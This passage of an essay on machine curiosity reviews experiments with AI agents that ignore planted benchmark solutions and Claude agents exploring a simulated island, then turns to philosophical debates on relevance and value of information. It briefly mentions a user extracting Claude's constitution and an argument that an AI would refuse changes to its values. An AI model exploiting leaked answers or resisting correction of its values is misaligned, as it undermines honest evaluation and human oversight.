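Many agents deal with forgetting by saving notes to files. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, since the improved predictions can be stored anywhere in the system, but they criticize how agents use the notes. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked and retrieves them for similar tasks. But it never makes a prediction that could turn out wrong, so it has no basis for choosing an action that would correct a wrong prediction.

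### Agents that overlook the answer

An experiment with agents on ordinary computing tasks supports the sceptical view. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they come across something useful that they weren't looking for. The researchers planted the complete solution to each task from three standard tests in the agent's surroundings. In two of the tests, it was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, the help page listed an extra command, described as returning the complete solution. The researchers ran every task ten times and counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it then opened, ran or requested it. The table gives the range across three models.

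| Test | Saw the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, calendars and other apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In 97.5% of its attempts at AppWorld tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw the description of a command that would give it the answers, and it used the command in 0.5% of attempts. It completed 43% of the tasks when the answers were available this way and 40.5% when they were not.

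To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what they wrote after seeing the solution. It found no case of suspicion. On the software repairs, more than 96% of the agents that did not use the solution never mentioned it. Renaming the file to say that it solved this specific task and that the agent should read it first made no difference. Varying the temperature setting from zero to one also made no difference, which fits Amayuelas and colleagues' view that more varied sampling is no substitute for investigation.

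More reasoning did help. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. A message sent when it found the file, asking it to reflect on what it had seen, raised that to 53%. Having more tools made agents use the solution less often. In one setup for the software repairs, a dedicated file editor cut use of the solution from 16% to 8%, perhaps because the agent began editing without looking around first.

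Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity" and conclude that even agents with the best settings ignore the solution most of the time. This is somewhat too strong for Terminal-Bench, where two of the three models used the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which they saw it. The models were also not the strongest of 2026. And the planted solutions were obviously useful, so an agent could use one without being curious in the strict sense. The experiment tests whether an agent notices that an observation is odd or important, which it must do before it can be curious about it.

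### Thirteen agents on an island

All of those agents had tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent without one. The researchers connected Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, to a body on a simulated island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agent received the position of every object as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. The researchers ran thirteen copies separately for thirty hours each, all with the model Claude Opus 4.7.

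Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island to its starting state. It kept only the agent's own files, including a diary of events and a notebook of facts and techniques.

The agents found many uses for a few objects. They stacked cubes, climbed, laid out stars and letters on the ground, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire. The Czech television news channel ČT24 reported that one agent, after its tower collapsed, arranged three cubes into a piece it named "Hubris". Another made a different picture from the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier pictures to avoid repeats. This looks more like an interest than a passing curiosity, since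 the agent kept returning to the same activity and varying it.

Some episodes closely resembled research. One agent noticed that a cube it threw while jumping went surprisingly high. A cube thrown straight up from the ground peaked at 8.8 units, while the same throw on the way up from a jump reached 25.6. The agent proposed that the cube inherits the thrower's velocity, which implied that a throw on the way down should fall short. It tried one, and the cube reached only 8.1. Another AI system had added this effect while writing the simulation, and Cloos and colleagues hadn't known about it.

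Another agent caught its own mistake. It recorded fifty successful rounds of juggling two cubes, then noticed that the whole run had taken 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw took to come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

### What the agents learned

To find out whether the agents had learned anything in the thirty hours, the researchers gave each of them four tasks, with an hour per task on a fresh copy of the island. They compared the results with those of thirteen new agents. Both groups used the same model, and only the contents of their memory files differed.

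The experienced agents did better on three of the four tasks. Asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, compared with more than half of the newcomers. On the fourth task, building the tallest single tower, the groups scored about the same, and two of the experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

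Cloos and colleagues then picked three experienced agents and deleted specific knowledge from their files. They ran each agent on every task five times with its notes intact and five times with the notes edited. One agent had recorded that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes, which matters for the tower task because the twelve original cubes are enough for only two towers. The agent typically built six towers with the note and two without it. Its results on the other tasks didn't change. A second agent took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its note about throwing in mid-jump, and 19 minutes without it. It also got more objects onto the Spire without the note, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

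The third agent built taller towers after the researchers removed a false claim from its notes, which said that cubes could not be stacked reliably by placing them and had to be thrown. Another agent recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body about two centimetres and that "Climbing is a dead end". It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, on an island where the other twelve agents climbed by jumping. In Loewenstein's terms, it perceived no gap in its knowledge, so it had no reason to try another jump.

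Cloos told ČT24 that the gains on new tasks are causal evidence that the agents' play shares some mechanisms with human and animal play. Deleting the agents' notes did show that the notes affected later performance, but only for three agents that the researchers selected. It didn't show that freely chosen activity teaches more than assigned activity would. Testing that would require a third group of agents that spent thirty hours following instructions.

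One of the newcomers behaved in a way that suggests the difference might be small. After building two towers, it declared the task complete and went to look at things it hadn't tried. It noticed an unfamiliar cube near the rock, threw the rock to see if more would appear, and used the extra cubes to build three more towers. So an agent with an assigned task discovered the trick within an hour. It also noticed something unexpected and investigated it, which most of Engländer and colleagues' agents failed to do. This case shows that a newer model can do this, but not how often it does.

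### How much came from the instructions

In the main runs, each island agent began with a file that included the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. The agents could simply have been following these instructions.

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the file and with much shorter opening instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the sentence about curiosity wasn't responsible, though five runs could be too few to detect a moderate effect. The researchers also gave the four later tasks only to agents from the main setup.

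Other prompts remained in place. The blank notebook came with advice to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. This basic guidance in scientific method may explain some of the agents' experiments. The system outside the agents also supplied much of their persistence, partly through automatic messages. In longer sessions without a reset, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, though curious people get tired too.

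The instructions were not enough to produce the behaviour in other models either. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started with the same curiosity file but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran in different programming assistants, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

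Much of the description of the agents' behavior depends on language models. Opus 4.7 read the transcripts of agents running on Opus 4.7 and assigned each stretch of activity to one of a fixed list of categories, which included "experiment". Because the labeling model uses language the way the agents do, its labels may rely too heavily on the agents' stated purposes. The tower counts, the agents' positions and the results of the deletions don't have this weakness, and they are the main evidence that the agents learned.

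### Curiosity as a trained trait

If Claude explores an island without being told to be curious, that tendency may come from its training. Anthropic tries to give its models a particular character, which it describes in *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the document with contributions from several Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version became public in late 2025, when a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Askell confirmed the document's role in training.

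In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will explore "its own existence with curiosity and openness" (quoted in The Decoder). Anthropic leaves open whether Claude feels anything, but writes that if Claude experiences something like "curiosity when exploring ideas", the experience matters to the company (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

This kind of training could make a model curious even in situations nobody planned for. Anthropic reports that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often broadly changes the model's idea of who it is. A model trained to be a curious character in conversation might therefore be one on an island too. That would fit the five runs without the curiosity file and the narrower behaviour of other companies' models. It remains a guess, because none of these studies compared versions of the same model trained with and without the constitution. Opus 4.7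 may also explore more because it is more capable. Its total on the researchers' measure of play, as scored by another language model, was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

Training an agent to be curious doesn't make its curiosity fake. Evolution and upbringing shaped human curiosity, and a child whose parents encouraged her to ask questions is no less curious for that. But training does make an agent's statements about its curiosity weaker evidence. When an agent writes that it is curious whether the ring will fit around its body, we would expect that sentence from a model trained to sound curious, whatever is going on inside it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the character the company describes. What an agent does when exploring means giving something up, or when its notes are wrong, is better evidence than what it says about itself.

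Engländer and colleagues' results also suggest that curious behaviour is harder to train than a curious manner. They tried three ways of training agents to act on unexpected information, and none made the agents use the planted solutions more often. Training on a narrow set of tasks seemed to make them do so less often. Given ten attempts at each AppWorld task, a model trained on AppWorld's own tasks used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for a model trained on a broader mix. The narrowly trained model was more likely to complete a task on a single attempt, which is what developers usually measure.

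### Which parts of curiosity the agents have shown

Nobody can yet tell from Claude's internal workings whether it chooses actions in order to learn. For such systems, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding that curiosity has not been demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than saying it is absent. They also propose a behavioural test for each of the first four commitments, and the island study can be compared against these tests.

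Retention is the best-supported commitment. The proposed test is whether an agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps its memory, but not after one that also wipes it. Cloos and colleagues ran this comparison, except that they measured task success instead of prediction accuracy. The experienced agents kept their advantage through complete resets, and in two cases deleting a single technique removed the corresponding skill.

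There is partial evidence that agents predict and update. In a full test, the agent would state a prediction before each action. Researchers would score the predictions against the outcomes, then check whether the agent's errors fell more than those of an agent that hadn't seen the same observations. The falling throw shows that an agent can make a risky prediction and test it, and the later tasks show that many agents picked up accurate knowledge. But no one scored their predictions across the thirty hours. The false notes and the overlooked solutions show that agents can update wrongly, or not at all, when the relevant information is in plain view.

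Acting to learn is the commitment closest to the ordinary meaning of curiosity, and it has the thinnest evidence. Researchers can test for it by checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task, and whether the preference disappears when they switch off the signal behind it. No one has identified such a signal in Claude. The island agents gave up nothing by exploring, because they had no other work. The students in the trivia experiments spent tokens and waited for answers, and requiring a similar sacrifice from an agent would reveal more. Researchers could, for example, give it a paid task with a deadline and measure how much of its time it spends on an object it doesn't understand.

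The agents picked their own activities, and different agents developed different habits from the same starting point. However, they were choosing within a small world that people had built, and most of their activities came from human culture, such as bowling, constellations, sundials and a heart made of cubes. Their choices look familiar because the model learned from what people have written, so they are weak evidence about what a machine would find interesting if it hadn't learned from human writing.

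## Does an inquirer need feelings like ours?

No one knows whether Claude felt anything as it explored its island, and some philosophers would deny that it was inquiring at all. Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland argued that if nothing matters to a system, nothing can be relevant to it. The enactivists, who study the mind as an activity of living bodies, add that things matter only to beings that must work to stay alive. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, argue that an AI could do what curiosity does by calculating what information is worth, and that it would have no reason to want the feeling as well.

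### The problem of relevance

To have common sense, a computer must know which of its facts matter at a given moment. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls thinking that this was the difficulty, rather than storing the few million facts that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected to be enough. A teacher who writes "open windows" on the blackboard takes it for granted that the windows will stay as they are, but a program with a list of facts about the classroom has to work out which of them the writing has changed. This is a version of the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem more broadly as explaining how a system without magical powers can respond to what is relevant in its situation.

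Minsky proposed giving the computer "frames", or descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one. But Dreyfus pointed out that the computer would need a second frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and a third to determine when to use the second.

His best example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally it matters more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Experienced bettors recognize that such facts are important when they come across them, although nobody could have listed them all beforehand. An agent that has to choose its own questions faces the same difficulty, because almost anything could turn out to be worth asking about.

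Researchers often avoided the problem by deciding in advance what could be relevant. Dreyfus describes Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins and the player kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi responded to each object according to the object's role in the game, but the program's designers had already decided what the possible roles were.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they never face a neutral list of facts. In a classroom that gets too warm, a person notices the windows because she is hot and has opened windows before. He concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if its designers gave it a model of a body much like ours, with similar needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought this had no chance of happening.

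Language models are a difficult case for that conclusion. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss the sentence "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that a box won't usually fit inside a fountain pen, so the pen is probably a playpen. But if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. The AI programs of the 1970s had to search through far too many combinations of stored facts. Today's language models usually handle such sentences well, without a body or a model of one.

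Language models learned to recognise what matters to people from text written by people with bodies. Haugeland distinguished original meaning from derivative meaning, which something gets from a source that already has meaning. Relevance can be derivative in much the same way. A model can learn that goldenrod matters to a horse with an allergy because people who cared about races wrote about such things. Dreyfus may therefore be right that human needs are the source of what is relevant to humans, but wrong that a machine must share those needs to recognise it. A model that learns relevance this way is likely to do worst in situations nobody has written about. Current agents also overlook useful things in more ordinary situations, such as solution files in their own working folders.

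### Giving a damn

Haugeland summed up his complaint as "Computers don't give a damn", a line Epoché Magazine (2023) quotes in an argument against trusting software with life-and-death decisions. He originally made the point about language. *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes from Lancaster University, retells his story of a woman whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. She sheepishly let down her jeans, pulled out the rat and got a round of applause. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness, and a translator can choose the right one only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that only a being with a sense of itself, and of how others might see it, could understand her embarrassment.

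The story no longer works as a test of translation. A good language model will normally choose a word for embarrassment and can explain why the story is funny. Haugeland could still say that the model has only learned how embarrassed people write.

Haugeland's argument about science is harder to dismiss. Scientists put their theories at risk by making claims that an experiment could contradict. When theory and observation conflict, someone has to treat the conflict as a problem and work to resolve it. He concluded that a person who didn't give a damn about such conflicts could not be a scientist. A scientist must also be prepared to give up the whole theory if years of effort fail to resolve them.

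Much of this is behaviour that researchers could look for in a machine. They could check whether it notices that a result contradicts its beliefs, spends effort finding out why, and withdraws a claim it would have been convenient to keep. The island agent that cancelled its own juggling record did this on a small scale, unlike the agent that dismissed climbing as a dead end.

Haugeland meant something more than behaviour. He thought that a person can refuse to follow a rule because of who she is, whereas a computer must execute whichever program has the highest priority. He called the suggestion that people may also be following some higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile", which gives little reason to share his conviction. The commitment he describes also differs from felt curiosity. A scientist who spends a dull afternoon checking a table of figures may feel no wish to know the answer,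 only an obligation to get it right. If Haugeland is right, an inquirer must be committed to the truth but need not feel excited about it.

### The argument from living bodies

Enactivists trace caring back to staying alive. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, distinguish between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already determined what the pieces are, which moves are possible and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where the cues are scarce and ambiguous and no one has set the problem. Jaeger and colleagues argue that algorithms can't get from a large world to a small one by themselves. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

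- A feature of the world is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders the organism's goals. A system that wants nothing has no basis for sorting features.
- Living things have goals of their own because they constantly rebuild themselves from the materials around them, and die if they stop. Following Ezequiel Di Paolo and others, Jaeger and colleagues hold that the most basic standard of right action is whatever keeps the organism alive. Machines have only the purposes that people give them.
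- No one can list in advance every feature that could become relevant, and relevant features have no single property in common. A program that searched for the right features would first need to limit its search, which would require another search for the right limits.

The regress at the end is a more general form of the one Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames. It would defeat organisms too if they had to complete the search, but they rely on rough habits and often miss something important. An algorithm could also stop early and do well enough. Jaeger and colleagues reply that any rough rule already assumes someone has decided what kind of situation it applies to. They accept that a program can imitate the process, and claim only that it can never capture all of it. An AI that nearly always asked sensible questions would be consistent with that claim.

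The need to survive also leaves much of what people want to know unexplained. It explains why someone would ask whether a mushroom is poisonous, but not why she would wonder what causes the tides. Enactivists would still have to explain how needs for food and safety grew into an interest in astronomy, and once they do, it is no longer obvious that the interest depends on being alive.

Even if Jaeger and colleagues' argument succeeds, it doesn't make felt curiosity necessary. They attribute goals to every organism, including bacteria, and state that pursuing such goals does not require consciousness, so a bacterium would pass their test without feeling curious. They exclude today's AI systems because the systems aren't alive.

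### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states, whatever the system is made of. On this view, an outcome matters to a system if the system works to bring it about, finds new ways when the old ones fail and gives up other things for it.

One objection to functionalism is that it implies a thermostat cares about the temperature of a room. Functionalists can answer that a thermostat has one response to one signal and never gives up anything, while a dog looking for its owner can respond in many ways and will miss a meal to keep looking. An AI system could fall anywhere between them, depending on what it can do.

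*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* defends a similar position on language, claiming that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Most of the argument depends on falsifiability. If a model translates the rat story correctly and can answer any further question about it, anyone who says it doesn't understand embarrassment has to explain what is missing and how we could tell. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because they lacked abilities such as calculation, while critics now deny that machines, which can calculate, have minds because they lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

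In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus observed that computers were good at logic and bad at abilities that people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Neural networks have since become very good at recognising patterns. This removes one of the failures that made his explanation attractive, though it doesn't refute what he wrote about needs and bodies.

The functionalist reply is strong against the claim that a machine can't treat anything as relevant, but it is less decisive about feelings. If feelings are also functional states, a machine with the full functional organisation of human curiosity would feel curious, including restlessness while a question is open and satisfaction when it is answered. A machine with only part of that organisation might not. Many philosophers also doubt that we can tell what, if anything, a system feels from a description of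 its functions.

### A machine with something at stake

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, treat machines' lack of caring as an engineering problem. They observe that AI researchers often equate intelligence with achieving goals without saying whose goals they are. In living things, homeostasis keeps conditions such as body temperature within the range needed for life, and organisms with minds feel how well this is going. Man and Damasio propose building machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, with self-preservation as an overriding goal.

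A machine with something like feelings would have to be easy to damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that feelings signal that something needs repair, and that a robot can sense a threat only if it can perceive its own internal state. Soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid metal, could provide a vulnerable body. Neural networks could help the machine relate changes in that body to events around it. Man and Damasio expect this machine to have equivalents of feelings and to cope better with varied environments.

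This was a proposal that an experiment could test. Researchers could build two robots with the same body and sensors. One would have to keep itself in working order, while the other would receive an ordinary reward for avoiding the same kinds of damage and be repaired by technicians overnight. If both explored equally well, a numerical reward would be enough to make things relevant to a robot, and actual vulnerability would add little.

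Enactivists probably wouldn't accept either robot. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish motivation that arises from an organism's own fragility from motivation imposed from outside, and a robot with soft skin still doesn't build itself. The proposal also has a more practical limitation, since a machine with needs wouldn't necessarily ask human questions. The robot would have good reason to ask which surfaces tear its skin and where it can next recharge, but no comparable reason to ask what causes cancer.

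### Curiosity as a calculation

In AI safety, a trait is called convergent if very different minds would probably arrive at it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that seeking information is convergent, because almost any goal is easier to reach with a better picture of the world. But they deny that the emotion of curiosity is convergent. They argue that a mind can investigate things without enjoying discovery, although people tend to assume it can't. An earlier forum post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, makes the same case and compares the mistake to assuming that an AI must have a survival instinct.

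Their main alternative is to calculate the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect a decision to turn out if it answers a question first. In symbols,

VOI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a].

Here o is a possible answer, P(o) is its probability, a is an action and U is how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. The sum is the U the agent can expect if it hears the answer and then chooses the best action. The value of the answer is this sum minus the U the agent can expect if it chooses without the answer. The question is worth asking if that value is greater than what the agent loses by asking.

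Yudkowsky and Soares mention an odd patch of dirt that might hide buried treasure. Suppose the chance of treasure is 2%, the treasure is worth 100, digging costs 5, and a perfect test for treasure costs 0.5. Digging without the test has an expected result of 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3, so an agent that can't test should walk on and get 0. An agent that can test will dig only when the treasure is there, and gain 100 − 5 = 95. Its expected gain before subtracting the cost of the test is 0.02 × 95 = 1.9, which is more than 0.5, so it should use the test.

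If the treasure is worth only 20, the same test is worth 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, which is less than it costs, so the agent should not pursue the question. The table adds a third case, in which the treasure is valuable enough to justify digging without a test.

| Treasure worth | Digging without a test | Best choice without a test | Expected result with a free test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
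| 20 | −4.6 | Walk on (0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | −3 | Walk on (0) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 1 | Dig (1) | 5.9 | 4.9 |

With a treasure worth 300, the test is useful because it saves the agent from digging empty holes. At these probabilities and costs, the test becomes useful when the treasure is worth more than 30.

The ground, the odds and the test are the same in every row. An agent rewarded for information gain would treat the rows alike, since a perfect answer always provides about 0.14 bits. Only the value of the treasure differs, and it determines whether the question is worth asking. Two agents who agree on every fact can therefore have good reasons to investigate different things. The formula also answers part of Dreyfus's complaint, because it ranks questions by what the agent wants. But someone or something has to supply those wants, because no question is worth asking if U is zero everywhere.

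### Boredom and the exploration schedule

People also explore because they get bored. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could instead follow a schedule that balances trying new options against using the best one found so far. The usual textbook example of this tradeoff is choosing among levers that give different rewards.

Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 5. An untried lever has a 10% chance of always giving 6, and otherwise always gives nothing. With n pulls left, staying with the familiar lever gives a total of 5n. Trying the other lever once, then keeping whichever is better, gives an average total of 5.1n − 4.5, so the trial is worthwhile when more than 45 pulls remain. Unlike an agent following this calculation, a bored person might switch with only ten pulls left, or get tired of the better lever after finding it.

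Their example is an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one over and over in all the other galaxies it controls. A human would find this unbearable, but the AI has no reason to regard its lack of boredom as a defect.

The example depends on the best recipe staying the best. In a world that changes, an agent has to keep checking options it rejected earlier, so a good schedule would never reduce exploration to zero. From outside, this might look much like a lasting interest, but it would end if the agent became confident that nothing it cared about could change.

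### Would an AI want to be curious?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could understand how enjoyable curiosity is and still decline to adopt it. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and wouldn't want to change back. But it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it refuses, because cubes are all it currently cares about. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made her care only about titanium cubes, because she decides by what she cares about now, even though she would be glad afterwards that she had taken it.

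They compare being offered curiosity to being offered a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and enjoying it wouldn't help them buy groceries. It might even delay them if they kept opening and closing the door.

The argument is convincing for an AI that already investigates well and has no wish to enjoy investigating. It applies less to an AI that starts with a drive to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may acquire such a drive from training, by coming to want useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these instincts to differ from human curiosity, and think an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it could.

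The titanium cubes example suggests a reason to doubt that the replacement would happen. An AI that values discovery for its own sake would object to losing that value, just as the cube-maker objects to happiness, because the loss would lead to less discovery. It would make the change only if it wanted other things more. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by describing the pressure towards efficiency as applying to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional way. So a great deal depends on the values an AI first gets from training, which nobody can yet reliably predict.

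### Discoveries nobody can foresee

The treasure calculation was easy because the possible answers and their benefits were known. Much of the case for curiosity rests on discoveries whose benefits no one could have predicted. Mathematicians, for example, studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the textbook definition adds up specific benefits from specific answers. They argue that an AI could also learn from experience which kinds of questions tend to prove useful for reasons nobody anticipated. People already have a sense of this. They are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hands are still attached in the morning. An AI could adopt a policy of always investigating squawks and checking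 odd patches only when doing so takes little effort.

Simple averages can support such a policy. If an agent has checked 500 odd patches and found something useful under five of them, worth 80 each, then a check has been worth 0.8 on average. If each check uses resources worth 0.5, the agent should keep checking, even though it doesn't know what it will find next.

This works less well when most of the benefit comes from a few enormous successes. Suppose one inquiry in 10,000 leads to a discovery worth a million. The average inquiry is worth 100, but an agent that makes 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. It would then conclude from its own record that such inquiries are worthless. It could study human history instead, but successful investigations are far better preserved there than those that led nowhere.

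The agent also has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. It could compare the patch with odd patches in general, with patches near old houses, or with stains left by leaking oil, and each comparison gives a different estimate. To choose a comparison, the agent has to judge what is relevant, which is the problem the calculation was supposed to handle.

Neither difficulty gives felt curiosity much of an advantage. Evolution also shaped curiosity using only past cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that people enjoyed stories about Thor's thunderbolts and are often bored by the more useful mathematics of lightning. A drive can, however, keep an inquirer going when its earlier questions have led to little. An AI could do the same by setting aside a fixed share of its time for questions with no visible use, although it would have to choose that share without knowing what the questions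 will yield.

### When calculating costs too much

The treasure example left out the time and energy that calculation takes. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 odd patches, and working out the value of testing each one takes time and energy worth 0.1. The calculations alone would use up 100, as much as the treasure is worth. Planning a series of tests would take even more calculation, because ten tests can be done in more than 3.6 million different orders, even before the agent considers how each result should affect the next choice.

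The agent could first calculate which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes computation. At some point it has to follow a rule without evaluating it. A rule that takes little computation, such as looking into whatever surprises it, can be better than an exact method that takes more than the agent has available. Designers of game-playing agents made a similar compromise when they used prediction error or novelty because learning progress took too much computation.

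Limited computation therefore favours built-in tendencies to explore, even in a very intelligent agent, since a more intelligent agent will also face larger problems. But the agent need not value exploring for its own sake. It might follow a rule of exploring only as long as the rule seemed useful, as a driver keeps to a familiar shortcut until the road closes. Training may not distinguish between an agent that follows such a rule and one that wants to explore, because they would behave differently only when exploring stopped being useful.

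### What the calculation leaves behind

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish three parts of human curiosity: the impulse to investigate, the pleasure of finding out, and the approval of curiosity that makes people fond of a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. A machine can use calculation in place of the impulse, and they see no need to reproduce the rest. They cite Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players without feeling excited about winning.

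Chess is a weak example against the enactivists, who regard it as a small world in which people have already settled what matters. Even so, an inquirer can probably do without felt curiosity, because the calculation of what information is worth doesn't refer to pleasure or discomfort, and none of the critics has identified a step in an inquiry that only a feeling could perform. A given AI might still feel curious, since feelings could accompany efficient investigation without playing any part in the calculation.

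An AI that only calculated the value of information would still behave differently from a curious person. The students in the trivia experiments gave up tokens and time for answers they had no use for, and people also spend time following the search for distant planets or reading about extinct animals. Such an AI would seek those answers only if it expected them to serve some other goal, or had learned that answers of that kind often do.

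## What makes a question worth asking?

The value-of-information calculation takes an agent's wants as given, whether or not they are sensible. An agent that wanted an exact census of a beach could use it to plan years of counting, and every step of the plan would be rational. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent would be overlooking anything, or whether a question is worth asking only relative to what somebody happens to want.

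### Trivial truths

Most philosophers who discuss trivial truths conclude that inquirers want significant truths, and that significance is something more than truth. William Alston remarked that if inquiry aimed only at truth, people could hardly do better than to memorize telephone directories, which he thought absurd. Grimm (2011), in *What Is Interesting?*, compares the question of how many grains of sand are in a random patch of the Sahara with one that physicists study at the CERN laboratory, whether every known particle of matter has a counterpart in dark matter. The second seems far more worth answering, even if neither answer is ever of any use.

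In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) thinks they conclude this too quickly. He imagines two doors, one hiding the distance between two grains of sand and the other the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer would open the second door. But an inquirer offered "Affan has a daughter" or "Affan has a daughter and a son" would also pick the second, only because it contains more truth. The sentence about stars may contain many truths too: that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds consist of hydrogen. Grammar is a poor guide to how many truths a sentence contains, and Treanor compares counting truths by the sentence to measuring whisky by the swig. Bertrand Russell observed, for example, that "Socrates is dead" is really two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now.

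A thousand grains of sand have 499,500 distances between pairs, and someone could write a true sentence about each. But all the distances follow from the grains' positions, which take only 3,000 numbers to record, so most of the sentences add no new information.

Even so, a surveyor could go beyond a thousand grains. If only the quantity of truth matters, a large enough survey should eventually contain more truth than the theory of how stars form, and an inquirer ought to prefer the survey. To avoid this result, Treanor would need a way of measuring truth, and he doesn't offer one. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, points out that most inquiries could yield infinitely many truths, and that no one can compare these infinities without already knowing which truths matter more.

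Alston and another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, tried to restrict the aim of inquiry to truths about topics that interest us or matter to us. Grimm replies that this still includes trivial truths, because the 323rd number in the Wichita telephone directory greatly interests anyone who wants to call that person. Curiosity doesn't separate interesting questions from trivial ones either, since someone can drop everything to remember who sang a familiar song without thinking the question interesting. People can also find a topic interesting without pursuing it. Many people who bought Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* seem to have put it down after a few pages, and Grimm suspects that they still found cosmology interesting but doubted they could follow it.

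*Veritists* hold that only true belief has fundamental value for an inquirer. According to *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023), they often answer the objection that some truths are pointless by ranking some truths as more significant than others, and critics reply that this is inconsistent, because they no longer value truth as such. Anyone who ranks truths also needs to explain where the ranking comes from.

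### Maps and significance graphs

Philip Kitcher argues that human purposes make a question worth asking. In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he describes the scientist as an artisan whose work should respond to the concerns of the wider community. Much of his case rests on a comparison with maps, which Brown (2010) illustrates with examples in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*. A topographic map shows hills and rivers, while a subway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, which makes it easier for passengers to use. An atlas that served every purpose would have to include everything, and only the territory itself does that. Which map is best therefore depends on what someone wants to do with it, and Kitcher thinks the same is true of science.

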